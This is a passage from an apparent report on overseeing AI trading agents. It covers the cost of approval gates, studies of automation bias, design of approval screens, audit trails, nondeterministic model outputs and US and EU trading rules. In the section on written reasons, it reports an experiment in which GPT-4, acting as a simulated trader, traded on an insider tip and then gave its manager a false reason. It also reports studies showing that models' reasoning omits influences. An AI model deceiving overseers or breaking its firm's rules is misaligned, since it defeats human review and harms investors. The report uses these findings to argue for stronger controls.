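so the gate gains $175 per order. If reviewers face hundreds of requests and catch only 10%, the benefit falls to $40 and the gate loses $25 per order. It breaks even when reviewers catch about 16% of bad orders ($65 / $400).

Requiring approval for small orders can therefore make reviewing large ones lose money. Suppose a firm sends reviewers ten large orders a day, for a net gain of $1,750. It then adds 200 small orders a day, for which a mistake costs only $500 and review and delay cost $5 per order. If the extra work cuts the catch rate to 10% for all orders, reviewing the large ones now loses $250 a day in total. Reviewing the small ones loses another $800, because each $5 review prevents only $1 of losses on average.

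The formula leaves out the profit lost when reviewers reject good orders. If they reject 5% of good orders, and each rejected order would have earned $500, that adds about $25 to the cost of every review and raises the break-even catch rate to about 22%. The formula also uses averages, so a firm that could not survive one very large loss should sometimes pay for an approval step that loses money on average.

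Other controls can reduce the benefit of review. In the example, a hard limit that keeps any single loss below $5,000 cuts the benefit to at most $60, slightly less than the cost of review. A code check that removes half the bad orders before anyone sees them halves the benefit to $120, which is still more than the cost of review.

The catch rate is the hardest figure to know, but a firm can measure it by adding test orders with planted faults to the ones reviewers see, and using code to block those test orders from reaching the market. If reviewers approve eight out of ten test orders, their catch rate is about 20%.

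### How often people catch a model's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested it in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, using an online experiment run in April and May 2026. Participants chose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For any given investment, one fund was better however the market moved.

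Investors could calculate which of the two funds was better. On an investment of 45 units, one fund charged 2 units up front and 9% at the end, leaving 43 × 0.91, or 39.1 units, before any change in the index. The other charged 6 units and 3%, leaving 39 × 0.97, or 37.8 units. Some investors received advice from a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or from another participant. Each adviser had a randomly chosen fund to promote.

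| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid for success | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund, but only a minority did after the chatbot gave them bad advice. Telling investors that the bank had a stake in their choice made no detectable difference. In the cost example, a catch rate of 34.4% would make an approval gate worth about $138 per order. But the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and faulty research summaries usually aren't written that way. An agent told to write only the bull case is more like the chatbot.

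In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave found lower catch rates on reasoning problems. Their 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. People working alone answered about 46% of questions correctly. This rose to 71% with correct advice and fell to roughly 31% with faulty advice, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. PsyPost also reports that access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even when the chatbot was wrong. Faulty advice lowered accuracy regardless of time pressure or incentives. At a catch rate of 19.7%, the gate in the example would be worth $79 per order, barely more than it costs.

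Warnings may not be enough either. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked marketing and sales professionals to find mistakes in a model's data analyses. Participants struggled even though the researchers repeatedly warned them that the AI often made mistakes.

Finance professionals may be harder to mislead. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) had 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank assess personal loans before and after seeing an AI's risk rating. The ratings came from a conventional prediction model in 2021, not a language model. The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases, so they did not simply approve what they saw. But overruling the AI showed no accuracy benefit. The bankers' recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that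 could be chance.

The bank's customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved. A follow-up experiment suggested that this came more from emotional trust than from a belief that the advice was better. Following the advice more closely benefited customers because it was mostly sound. A label such as "reviewed by an analyst" on a faulty research report could do harm if it leads colleagues to check the report less carefully.

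*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Evidence of bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and stronger among paid online participants with no stake in the result. An analyst with a bonus at risk may therefore catch more errors than the investors in the fund experiment did. But none of these experiments had finance professionals approve a language model's orders, so the 60% in the cost example is an assumption that each firm would need to test.

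### What too many requests do

People can approve actions they should refuse, even when they get few requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

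One group approved or rejected every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In a second group, a model screened the actions first, which cut approval requests from 18 to 10 per person, and people blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. A third group wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. This group received 10.9 approval requests on average and blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions.

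The standing rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did. Some may have approved a lounge pass because they decided they wanted it, rather than by oversight. Some participants in the third group were also recruited later than the others, so the comparison is not fully random. The result still gives brokers a reason to offer a few firm limits, such as "never spend more than $500 a day", alongside the option to ask.

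Repeated requests can also make reviewers less careful. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, growing less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when rushed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some users do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. Some reports fall into both groups. Incident reports can't show how often approval works, and findings about software developers may not apply to traders, but the Citigroup trader similarly overrode a list of 711 warnings.

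A firm can start by asking people for fewer approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting its coding agent act freely inside a closed-off environment cut approval prompts by 84%. The separate account at Robinhood limits an agent in a similar way, because the agent can trade only the money in it. A large transfer into the account should need its own approval, since it increases the amount the agent can trade.

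*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes ways to keep reviewers alert, including rotating them between tasks, adding deliberate friction and watching for poor-quality approvals. A firm could question a reviewer who approves 50 orders in two minutes. The paper also recommends that the person approving an action should not benefit from it. A portfolio manager whose bonus depends on trading more would be a poor choice to approve an agent's trades. The effect of these proposals on trading errors is untested.

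### What the approver has to see

A request that reads "Sell 100 shares? Approve / Reject" gives the reviewer almost nothing to check. For the share that fell from $50 to $46, a useful screen would show something like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Order | Sell 100 of the 100 shares held |
| Price when the trigger fired | $46.00 at 10:02 |
| Price now | $47.20, up 2.6% since the trigger |
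| Source passage | Company filing, page 3: "The customer will not renew its contract." |
| Changes since the last run | Verdict changed from "hold" to "sell"; one new filing; same model version |
| Strongest contrary evidence | Company filing, page 4: the contract provided 4% of sales |
| If nobody answers | The order expires at 11:02 |

The two prices let the reviewer see whether the reason for the trade still exists. AllPath's screen recalculates the current price each time the operator opens it. It also shows whether the market is open, because an order approved in the evening will trade at the next morning's price.

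Source passages let the reviewer check a claim without redoing the analysis. They are necessary because agents' research still contains invented claims, as *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found when it compared reports from four commercial research agents with professional ones. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that passages help. In its experiment, 14 analysts from two provincial securities bureaus looked for companies that exaggerated their use of AI. Those who received evidence for each claim found 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43.1% faster, with no significant difference in false alarms. The sample was very small, and the experiment covered only one kind of error, exaggeration.

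A fluent explanation from the model is a poor substitute for evidence the reviewer can easily check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A quoted sentence and a link to the filing make checking easy, whereas three paragraphs on why the sale is prudent mostly add claims for the reviewer to agree with.

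The list of changes shows what caused a new verdict. If only the model version differs, and the documents and price are the same, the reviewer should question the verdict before losing confidence in the share. Code can produce this list by comparing two saved runs, and should also fill in the price, quantity and holdings, since the agent may have them wrong. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to deceive reviewers.

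Contrary evidence is harder to automate because someone has to decide which evidence is strongest. In the example, the lost customer provided only 4% of sales, which the reviewer needs to know to judge how serious the loss is. A separate run of the model could search the original documents for the fact most likely to reverse the verdict and quote it, but it would miss any fact in a document that the workflow never retrieved.

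*The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests adding a "modify" button next to "approve" and "reject". A reviewer could then reduce a proposed sale to 50 shares instead of having to approve or reject the whole order. After any change, the code should apply its hard limits again, because a reviewer can mistype a number, as Citigroup's trader did. The guide also recommends marking irreversible actions.

### Forming a view before reading the model's summary

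A reviewer who sees the model's confident "sell" first may look for reasons to agree with it. The reviewer can instead read the price, the filing and the news, and write down a verdict with one reason, before opening the model's summary. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that making people decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance.

People who work this way keep some of their original view. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among 11 products, then showed them either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio that OpenAI models had produced in 2024. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. Of the 81% who changed anything, nearly all moved towards the advice, but on average only about halfway.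 Including a short written rationale made no detectable difference.

Experts can still abandon a correct view after seeing an AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in tissue samples were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. The 38 switches to a wrong answer give a 7% rate of automation bias, which looks low partly because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make switches to a wrong answer more frequent, but it made the errors larger.

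Everyone in both experiments gave their own answer first, so neither shows how much worse people would have done without that step. Answering first probably helps most when the decision depends on judgment, the reviewer can form a view from the documents in a reasonable time, and there are few requests. A large order based on a new filing meets all three conditions. The step adds nothing to a rebalancing trade, because code has already done the calculations, and it takes too long for an urgent sale.

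If the step adds ten minutes of an analyst's time at $150 an hour, each review costs $25 more. In the cost example, each percentage point on the catch rate is worth $4, so the step would have to raise the rate by just over six points to cover its cost.

### Other ways to control an agent

Approval is one of several controls, and a firm will usually need more than one.

| Method | When it acts | What it does well | Main weakness |
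|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Before the order | Stops large errors without anyone noticing them | Lets through bad orders below the limit |
| Approval gate | Before the order | Allows judgment about a single decision | Causes delay and depends on attention |
| Review after the fact | Hours or days later | Shows results and patterns without delaying orders | The loss may already have happened |
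| Sampling | Usually after the order | Estimates the error rate cheaply | Misses most individual errors |
| Second model as checker | Before the order | Screens many actions quickly | May share the first model's errors |
| Kill switch | During an incident | Stops further orders | Does not reverse completed trades |

Hard limits should come first because they work just as fast with two thousand orders as with two. They only check whether a $5,000 purchase is too large, not whether it is sensible.

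Review after the fact suits changes that do little harm before anyone reviews them. AllPath's operator typically took about a week to remove an unwanted rule, a delay that would be too long for a large order.

Sampling costs less still. Suppose an agent places 500 small orders a month, of which ten are bad, and an analyst checks 50 at random. With a 60% catch rate, the chance of finding at least one bad order is

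1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.60)⁵⁰ ≈ 45%

Over three months it rises to about 84%. The analyst does a tenth of the work and will miss most of the bad orders, but can learn what kinds of mistakes the agent makes. Sampling therefore suits research reports and small trades, where a single mistake does limited harm and may recur.

A second model can check work quickly but may miss the same errors as the first. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a pilot in which several AI agents analysed the same research question and reached different results because they made different analytical choices. Review by other AI agents did not remove the differences, and where results converged, the agents appeared to be imitating example papers instead of evaluating the work. A checking model should therefore not see the first model's verdict, which could sway it, as analysts' ratings swayed the models in *Fin-Bias*.

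A model can also choose which actions people review. In Yan's experiment, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants and let eight of the eleven necessary ones through without review. The screening worked, but people then approved 46% of the unrequested actions. The test covered only one scripted day, so the model's perfect score on seven actions is little evidence of how it would do with thousands of orders.

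A kill switch limits how long an incident lasts, and it is more useful the sooner it is triggered. A person has to notice the fault first, so it helps if code can trigger the switch too, for example after a set loss or number of orders in an hour. If the switch cancels every open order, it can also remove the stop orders that protect existing holdings. The firm should decide beforehand which stop orders to keep and who will manage the remaining positions once the agent has stopped.

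### The case for fewer gates

Each gate takes up reviewers' time whenever it is used. The CFA Institute blog post on investment firms' use of AI notes that the machine's output often looks plausible when it is wrong, so it needs continual checking, which reduces the value it adds. If an analyst needs 40 minutes to verify a report that would have taken an hour to write, the agent has saved only 20 minutes.

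Delay matters much more for some trades than for others. A retail investor probably loses little by waiting an hour to buy a share, as Wang's tests of trading on news suggest. Selling during a fall is different. Suppose a stop-loss order would sell 1,000 shares at $45, approval takes an hour, and the price falls by another 1% on average in that time. The delay costs $450. If 2% of such sales are mistakes, reviewers catch 60% of them, and buying the shares back would cost $500, the gate prevents an average loss of

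0.02 × 0.60 × $500 = $6

The gate would still lose money if the average further fall were only a tenth as large.

This is the argument for exempting risk-reducing trades from approval. AllPath goes further. Its caps on order value never block an order to close an option position because, as Zhang argues, a gate that can trap the operator in a position is itself a hazard. Closing trades still count towards the daily limit on the number of trades.

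The exemption needs a precise definition because a sale does not always reduce risk. If the agent sells 300 shares when the account holds 100, it is betting that the price will fall. Selling one of two positions that offset each other (a hedge) can also increase the possible loss. Code should therefore exempt an order only if it brings a position closer to zero without going past zero and the position is not hedging another one.

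Citigroup's error shows why risk-reducing orders still need a size check. The trader wanted to offset part of a client's trade, so a blanket exemption for such orders would have let the basket bypass the hard blocks that stopped more than half of it. These orders also need data checks, because a mistaken sale after an unadjusted share split would pass every test of whether it reduces risk.

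## What records allow an agent's action to be reconstructed?

Sampling and review after the fact work only if the software saved what the agent did. An audit trail is a time-stamped record from which a reviewer can reconstruct an action and its causes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank then needs to know which model version and instructions the chatbot was using that day and who had approved them. Such details are often scattered across engineering logs, settings files and emails, so the paper proposes keeping approvals and exceptions in the same record as the technical events.

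### The record of one trade

Suppose a small fund runs a workflow that reviews a share whenever its price falls 8% below the previous close. The invented record below covers one run.

| Item | What the software saved |
|---|---|
| Run | Number 4127, 17 November 2026 |
| Template | "Price-fall review", version 7, with the full text and the name of its last editor |
| Trigger | Previous close $50.00; price $46.00 at 10:02:00; vendor's time stamp 10:01:59 |
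| Data as they stood | Copies of the company filing, two news articles and the account's holdings, each with the time of retrieval |
| Model | Exact version identifier and the settings sent with the request |
| Prompt | Full text, including the system's standing instructions |
| Tool calls | Five calls with inputs and results; the fourth returned pages 3 and 4 of the filing |
| Output | Full report; verdict "sell 100 shares" because a customer will not renew its contract |
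| Code checks | Account holds 100 shares: pass. Order below $10,000: pass |
| Approver | Portfolio manager; opened the request at 10:31:20 and approved it at 10:33:05 |
| What the approver saw | Image of the screen: price $45.80, the passage on page 3, and "none found" under contrary evidence |
| Final check | Price $45.85 at 10:33:06, 8.3% below the close, so the condition still held |
| Order | Sell 100 shares at $45.50 or better; sent 10:33:07, with the broker's order number |
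| Fill | 100 shares at $45.82, 10:33:08 |

A month later the share price is back at $52, and the fund's owner asks why the fund sold. The recovery alone doesn't prove that the decision was bad. But according to the record, the agent had retrieved page 4, which listed the lost customer as only 4% of sales, and the approval screen showed no contrary evidence. The fund therefore needs to fix the step that searches for such evidence. If it had kept only records of the order and the fill, it might have blamed the approver.

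Some details are easy to record wrongly. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports logs that listed a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, as zero when the software had never sent that setting. In the same system, code that couldn't read a model's decision filled in a default, and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. A trading workflow with that fault could record repeated "hold" decisions as deliberate when the model had produced nothing usable. The record should also include failed attempts, rejected requests and runs that ended without a trade.

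Ordinary code should write the record, and the agent should have no means of editing it. One way to reveal later changes is to store a hash with each entry, a short code calculated from the contents:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Each log entry's hash depends on the one before it, so altering an entry changes its own hash and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the firm should send the latest hash to an outside party each day. A hash can't replace the saved content, because it shows that a document changed but not what it used to contain.

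### Why a rerun can give a different answer

A fund that saved only the template may not be able to recover the rest by running it again, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test that sent one request to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The 1,000 responses included 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

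The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change the totals. When two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. An investor's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

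Software can keep the order of additions constant. When it did, all 1,000 answers were identical, although a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for its own version. A firm that runs its own model can use such software, but one that uses a vendor's model depends on what the vendor offers.

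Differences in wording between a model's runs often don't matter. In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025), a model translated each code example ten times, and the versions differed in wording but all passed the same tests. Financial agents also seem to repeat their decisions more reliably than the steps that lead to them. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases. On average, 94% to 95% of a case's runs reached the most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common sequence of tool calls, inputs and results. With three runs, the lowest possible figure is 33%, which would mean that every run differed.

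In one case that was run three times, two runs found a record of 50 similar cases, while the third searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing. All three referred the problem to a person, so a rerun that reaches the same decision is weak evidence that the original run used the same documents.

The model may also have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates, since vendors update and retire versions. The data may change too. If the company in the example later splits its shares four for one, a data vendor will usually show that day's prices as $12.50 and $11.50. The fall is still 8%, but the order's minimum price of $45.50 is now far above both prices. A company may also restate its earnings, and a news site may correct a false headline that the agent had read.

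The software therefore has to save the data the agent received, along with the period each figure describes and when the agent retrieved it. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, also recorded the version of each source document and the passages the model used, so that a later replay could use the original text even if the document had changed.

### Why a written reason is not proof of the cause

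The report in the example gives the lost contract as the reason the fund should sell. The model generated both that explanation and the verdict, and the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm under pressure to improve its results, and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The model usually traded on the tip, although the set-up made clear that management disapproved of insider trading. It then usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The scenario was artificial and the model is long outdated, but the experiment shows why the record needs to include every message the agent received. A reviewer who saw only the report to the manager would not have learned about the tip.

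A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer, even when the model has no incentive to hide it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested how often models that used a hint in the question mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

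Trading agents' stated reasons are also open to doubt. In Wang's backtests, agents sold shares with bad headlines about as often when they couldn't see the headlines as when they could. An agent that cited a headline as its reason for selling might well have sold without seeing it.

An agent's written reasons can still affect whether a later checker approves its action. In *DFAH-Bench*, one model decided whether a banking agent could grant a referral offer that had expired. It approved 18 of 20 requests when it saw the agent's written rationale and 1 of 20 when it didn't. A second model blocked the expired offer every time. The result comes from one selected case, and removing the rationale also shortened the text, so length may have contributed to the difference. Even so, the software should save the agent's reasons, because a later checker may have relied on them.

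*Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends linking each explanation to an order number and a saved snapshot of the market. If the agent says it waited because the gap between buying and selling prices was wide, an auditor can use the snapshot to check how wide it was. This check tests whether the stated fact was true, but the agent could still have acted for another reason.

Removing one input at a time gives better evidence of cause. The fund could run the saved case 20 times with page 3 of the filing and 20 times without it. If the verdict is "sell" 18 times with the page and 17 times without it, the lost contract probably had little effect. If the verdict is "sell" only three times without the page, the page mattered. The test shows how the model tends to behave on this case, but it can't prove what happened in the original run.

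### Which records the rules require

US brokers must keep a record of every order, including those never executed. According to the government's online copy of the rule, eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, each record must show the order's terms, any change or cancellation, the account, the price, and when the broker received the order and sent it for execution. It must also identify the employee responsible for the account, if any, and anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer. The broker must mark orders placed under its own discretionary authority.

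If a customer enters an order electronically, a note of that fact is enough. A broker might treat an order from a customer's own agent the same way, and the required record would then not distinguish it from one the customer typed.

The companion rule, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires brokers to keep order records for at least three years and the daily record of purchases and sales for at least six. An electronic system must either preserve a time-stamped history that lets the broker recreate any altered or deleted record, or use storage that nobody can rewrite or erase.

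FINRA's advice on AI covers more of the agent's work, but it is not binding. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that the advice on monitoring is much more specific than the previous year's. The table compares FINRA's advice with the two binding rules.

| Record | Binding rules for US brokers | FINRA's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Order terms, account, times and price | Required | Existing rules apply |
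| Prompts and outputs | No specific requirement | Consider storing logs |
| Model version | No specific requirement | Consider tracking which version the firm used and when |
| Agent's actions and decisions | No specific requirement beyond the order | Consider how to track them |
| Trigger reading, saved data, approver's screen | No specific requirement | Not listed separately |

An AI output can still fall under a binding rule because of how the firm uses it. Brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years. *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) notes that chatbot replies can count as communications. A bull and bear report that a broker sends to a customer would probably count too.

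EU rules are more explicit about algorithms. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep enough records for supervisors to check their compliance. High-frequency traders must keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancellations. Firms' transaction reports also identify any algorithm that made the investment decision. These requirements can cover an agent that chooses and places trades, but they don't specifically require firms to keep its prompts or the documents it read.

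Khatchadourian and Franco go further and write that regulators demand proof that repeated runs give identical outputs. The two US rules contain no such general requirement. Under one provision, a broker that cannot reproduce a report on unusual account activity because its computer system has changed must instead produce the parameters that generated the report. The provision covers only those reports, but the same approach would suit an agent whose model no longer exists.

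Firms may also need records to support their claims. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* reports that examiners will check whether firms' AI operations and controls match what the firms tell investors. A firm that advertises human review of every trade would need approval records to show that those reviews took place.

### How auditors use the record

An auditor shouldn't sample only from the agent's own log, because the sample would exclude any trade missing from the log. Tracing the broker's fills back to the agent's runs reveals missing records. Tracing logged orders to the broker's records reveals orders that the log wrongly lists as sent, as happened at AllPath, where the broker had never created them.

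The sample can be fairly small if the auditor is looking for a common fault. Suppose 5% of runs lack an image of the approval screen. The chance that a random sample of 59 contains none of them is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

Rare faults need a more targeted search. The auditor could read every approval that took less than ten seconds, every order that someone changed after approval, and every trade in the first week of a new model version.

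An auditor can test an agent's decision with a controlled replay, in which the software returns the saved results of the agent's original data requests. In a live rerun, the agent fetches new data, so a different verdict may only reflect different information. A controlled replay has no saved result for a request the agent didn't make the first time, so the auditor has to decide in advance whether to stop the replay or report the data as unavailable.

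The number of replays affects how consistent an agent appears. If each run independently has a 90% chance of "sell" and a 10% chance of "hold", all of k runs agree with probability

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

That is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Agreement also doesn't show that the verdict is right. In *DFAH-Bench*, a small model gave the same answer three times when an explicit rule required a different one.

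Agreement between repeated runs also doesn't show that the record is complete. Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the logs of 48 runs, and the repeated runs still agreed perfectly because each log was missing the same steps. Checking for required tools caught half the damaged logs. Comparing the logs with a second record, made as each tool finished, caught all of them without a false alarm. Both records came from the same program, so the comparison would have missed a fault that affected both. A broker's or data vendor's own log would provide a more independent comparison.

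To find workflows that never ran, an auditor needs a list of the runs that should exist. A nightly report on 40 companies should produce 840 records in a month with 21 trading days, so if there are only 838, two are missing. For a price trigger, the auditor can take prices from another vendor, calculate when the condition was true, and compare those times with the log. This comparison would also reveal a strategy that someone forgot to activate, if the auditor starts from the strategies the firm intended to run.

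The auditor should not be the person who built the workflow. A builder may repeat the assumption that caused a fault, and has a reason to treat odd results as harmless. AllPath's separate reviewer, for example, found most of the listed faults before the code went live. The firm should still name an employee who is accountable for the agent. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, made a similar point at a Bloomberg conference and said accountability would matter more as agents became more autonomous.

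A detailed log can take hours to read. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) propose software that links each conclusion to the actions, files and checks that support it, so the reviewer doesn't have to search through every event. AI models can help with the reading, but they make mistakes. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) tested models as auditors of trading-agent records. The models often found mechanical evidence such as broken trading limits, but on eight tasks designed to tempt them into unsupported claims, they scored between 73.8% and 80.4%, and every model had at least one serious failure.

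### Storage and confidentiality

Text is cheap to store. If each run saves 2 megabytes and the fund reviews 40 companies on 250 nights a year, the 10,000 runs produce 20 gigabytes a year, or 120 gigabytes over six years. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing all six years of records costs $2.40 a month.

More frequent runs cost more to store. A full model run on each of the 40 companies every minute of the trading day would produce about 7.8 terabytes of records a year, and storing six years of them would cost around $940 a month. The fund can reduce this by saving each filing once and having later runs refer to that copy. If ordinary code checks the price and calls the model only when the trigger fires, checks that don't fire it need only one line each in the records.

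A complete record makes confidentiality harder to manage because it puts clients' holdings, planned trades, internal research and perhaps private messages in one place, where a single theft could expose them all. FINRA lists unintended storage and disclosure of sensitive data among the risks of agents, but the prompt logs it suggests would add to the data a firm stores. Data vendors' licences may also limit which copies a customer can keep.

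A firm can replace clients' names with codes and keep the key in a separate system, so most auditors never see who the clients are. It can also log every time someone opens a record. Removing more of the content protects clients better but may make a replay impossible. A replay can also expose the data again, because it sends the saved prompt back to the model's vendor unless the firm runs the model on its own computers.

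## What do financial rules require, and who bears the loss?

Regulators wrote most of the rules that govern an AI agent's trades before such agents existed. These rules bind the broker, adviser or investment firm, whether a person, a simple program or a language model chose the trade. They are fairly good at stopping very large or repeated orders, but they do much less for a customer whose agent makes an ordinary bad trade, because brokers' terms leave that loss with the customer.

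### The US market access rule

The SEC brought its case against Knight Capital under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches buyers and sellers), including those that let customers use their access. If a retail broker sends its orders to the exchange through another firm's access, that other firm must comply with the rule. The rule does not bind the customer or the company that made the model.

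The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to run most of the checks before an order reaches the market. A broker must set credit or capital thresholds in advance, for each customer and for itself, and reject orders that would exceed them. It must also reject orders whose price or size is out of range, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Its surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after a trade.

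The rule contains no dollar figures, so each broker decides which thresholds are "appropriate". If a broker sets sensible thresholds for a customer with $3,000, an order for $50,000 would fail. If a trigger keeps firing and the agent sends the same order every minute, the check for duplicates should stop the repeats. But if the agent acts on a false headline and puts the whole $3,000 into one share, the order passes every check, because the customer can afford it, the price is normal and there is only one order. The rule limits the risks that a broker's access creates for the broker and the market, and does not require the broker to judge whether a trade is a good idea.

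These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may assign some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker, but remains responsible for them. A spending cap in an agent's instructions, or in software on the customer's laptop, therefore can't replace the broker's own limit. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Certification does not guarantee that the controls work, as Knight Capital's unconnected position limit showed.

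### What FINRA expects of brokers that use agents

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each member firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to its business. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so the duty is the same for an agent as for any other tool. If a firm uses a language model in its supervisory system, for example to look for suspicious trades, FINRA suggests that the firm's procedures address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy.

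The risks listed in FINRA's 2026 oversight report include agents acting without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them. FINRA does not forbid agents from acting without approval, and leaves firms to decide which actions need it. It also suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and how to restrict what it does. Ruppert describes agents that execute trades "with varying levels of human oversight" but does not say which level is enough. He also states that his post creates no new requirements or interpretations.

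This allows a firm to let an agent place small orders without human approval, but the firm must be able to defend that choice. Suppose a broker's own agent makes 300 bad trades of $200 each. FINRA would probably ask whether the firm had tested the agent, capped its daily total and checked a sample of its trades. Evidence of all three would help the firm's defence more than showing that staff had approved each trade without reviewing it.

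### The EU's standards for algorithmic trading

EU rules prescribe the controls in more detail. RTS 6, a set of technical standards that has applied since 2018, binds investment firms that use algorithmic trading. EU law defines this as trading in which a computer decides details such as whether or when to place an order, its price or its quantity, with limited or no human intervention. The standards do not normally cover a private investor whose agent places orders through a retail broker's app.

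A firm may still be subject to algorithmic trading rules when a person approves each order. Under a related EU regulation, human intervention counts as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. A firm whose agent picks the share and the quantity therefore can't assume that a trader's approval makes the trade manual.

The standards cover the life of an algorithm:

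- Before it goes live, the firm must test it in an environment separate from real trading and set limits on the number of instruments, the value of orders and the size of positions. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch and any substantial update.
- While it trades, code must enforce limits on price, value and volume. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts arriving within five seconds of a problem.
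- In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders at once, which the standards call "kill functionality".
- Every year, the firm must assess its systems and controls and validate them.

Another control, which suits scheduled agents especially well, is a limit on repeated executions. After a set number, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If a faulty trigger sells 100 shares every minute, a limit of 20 executions stops it after 2,000 shares, instead of the 39,000 it would sell over a full US trading session. A person then has to decide whether to restart the system, which is a better use of attention than approving each of the 20 orders.

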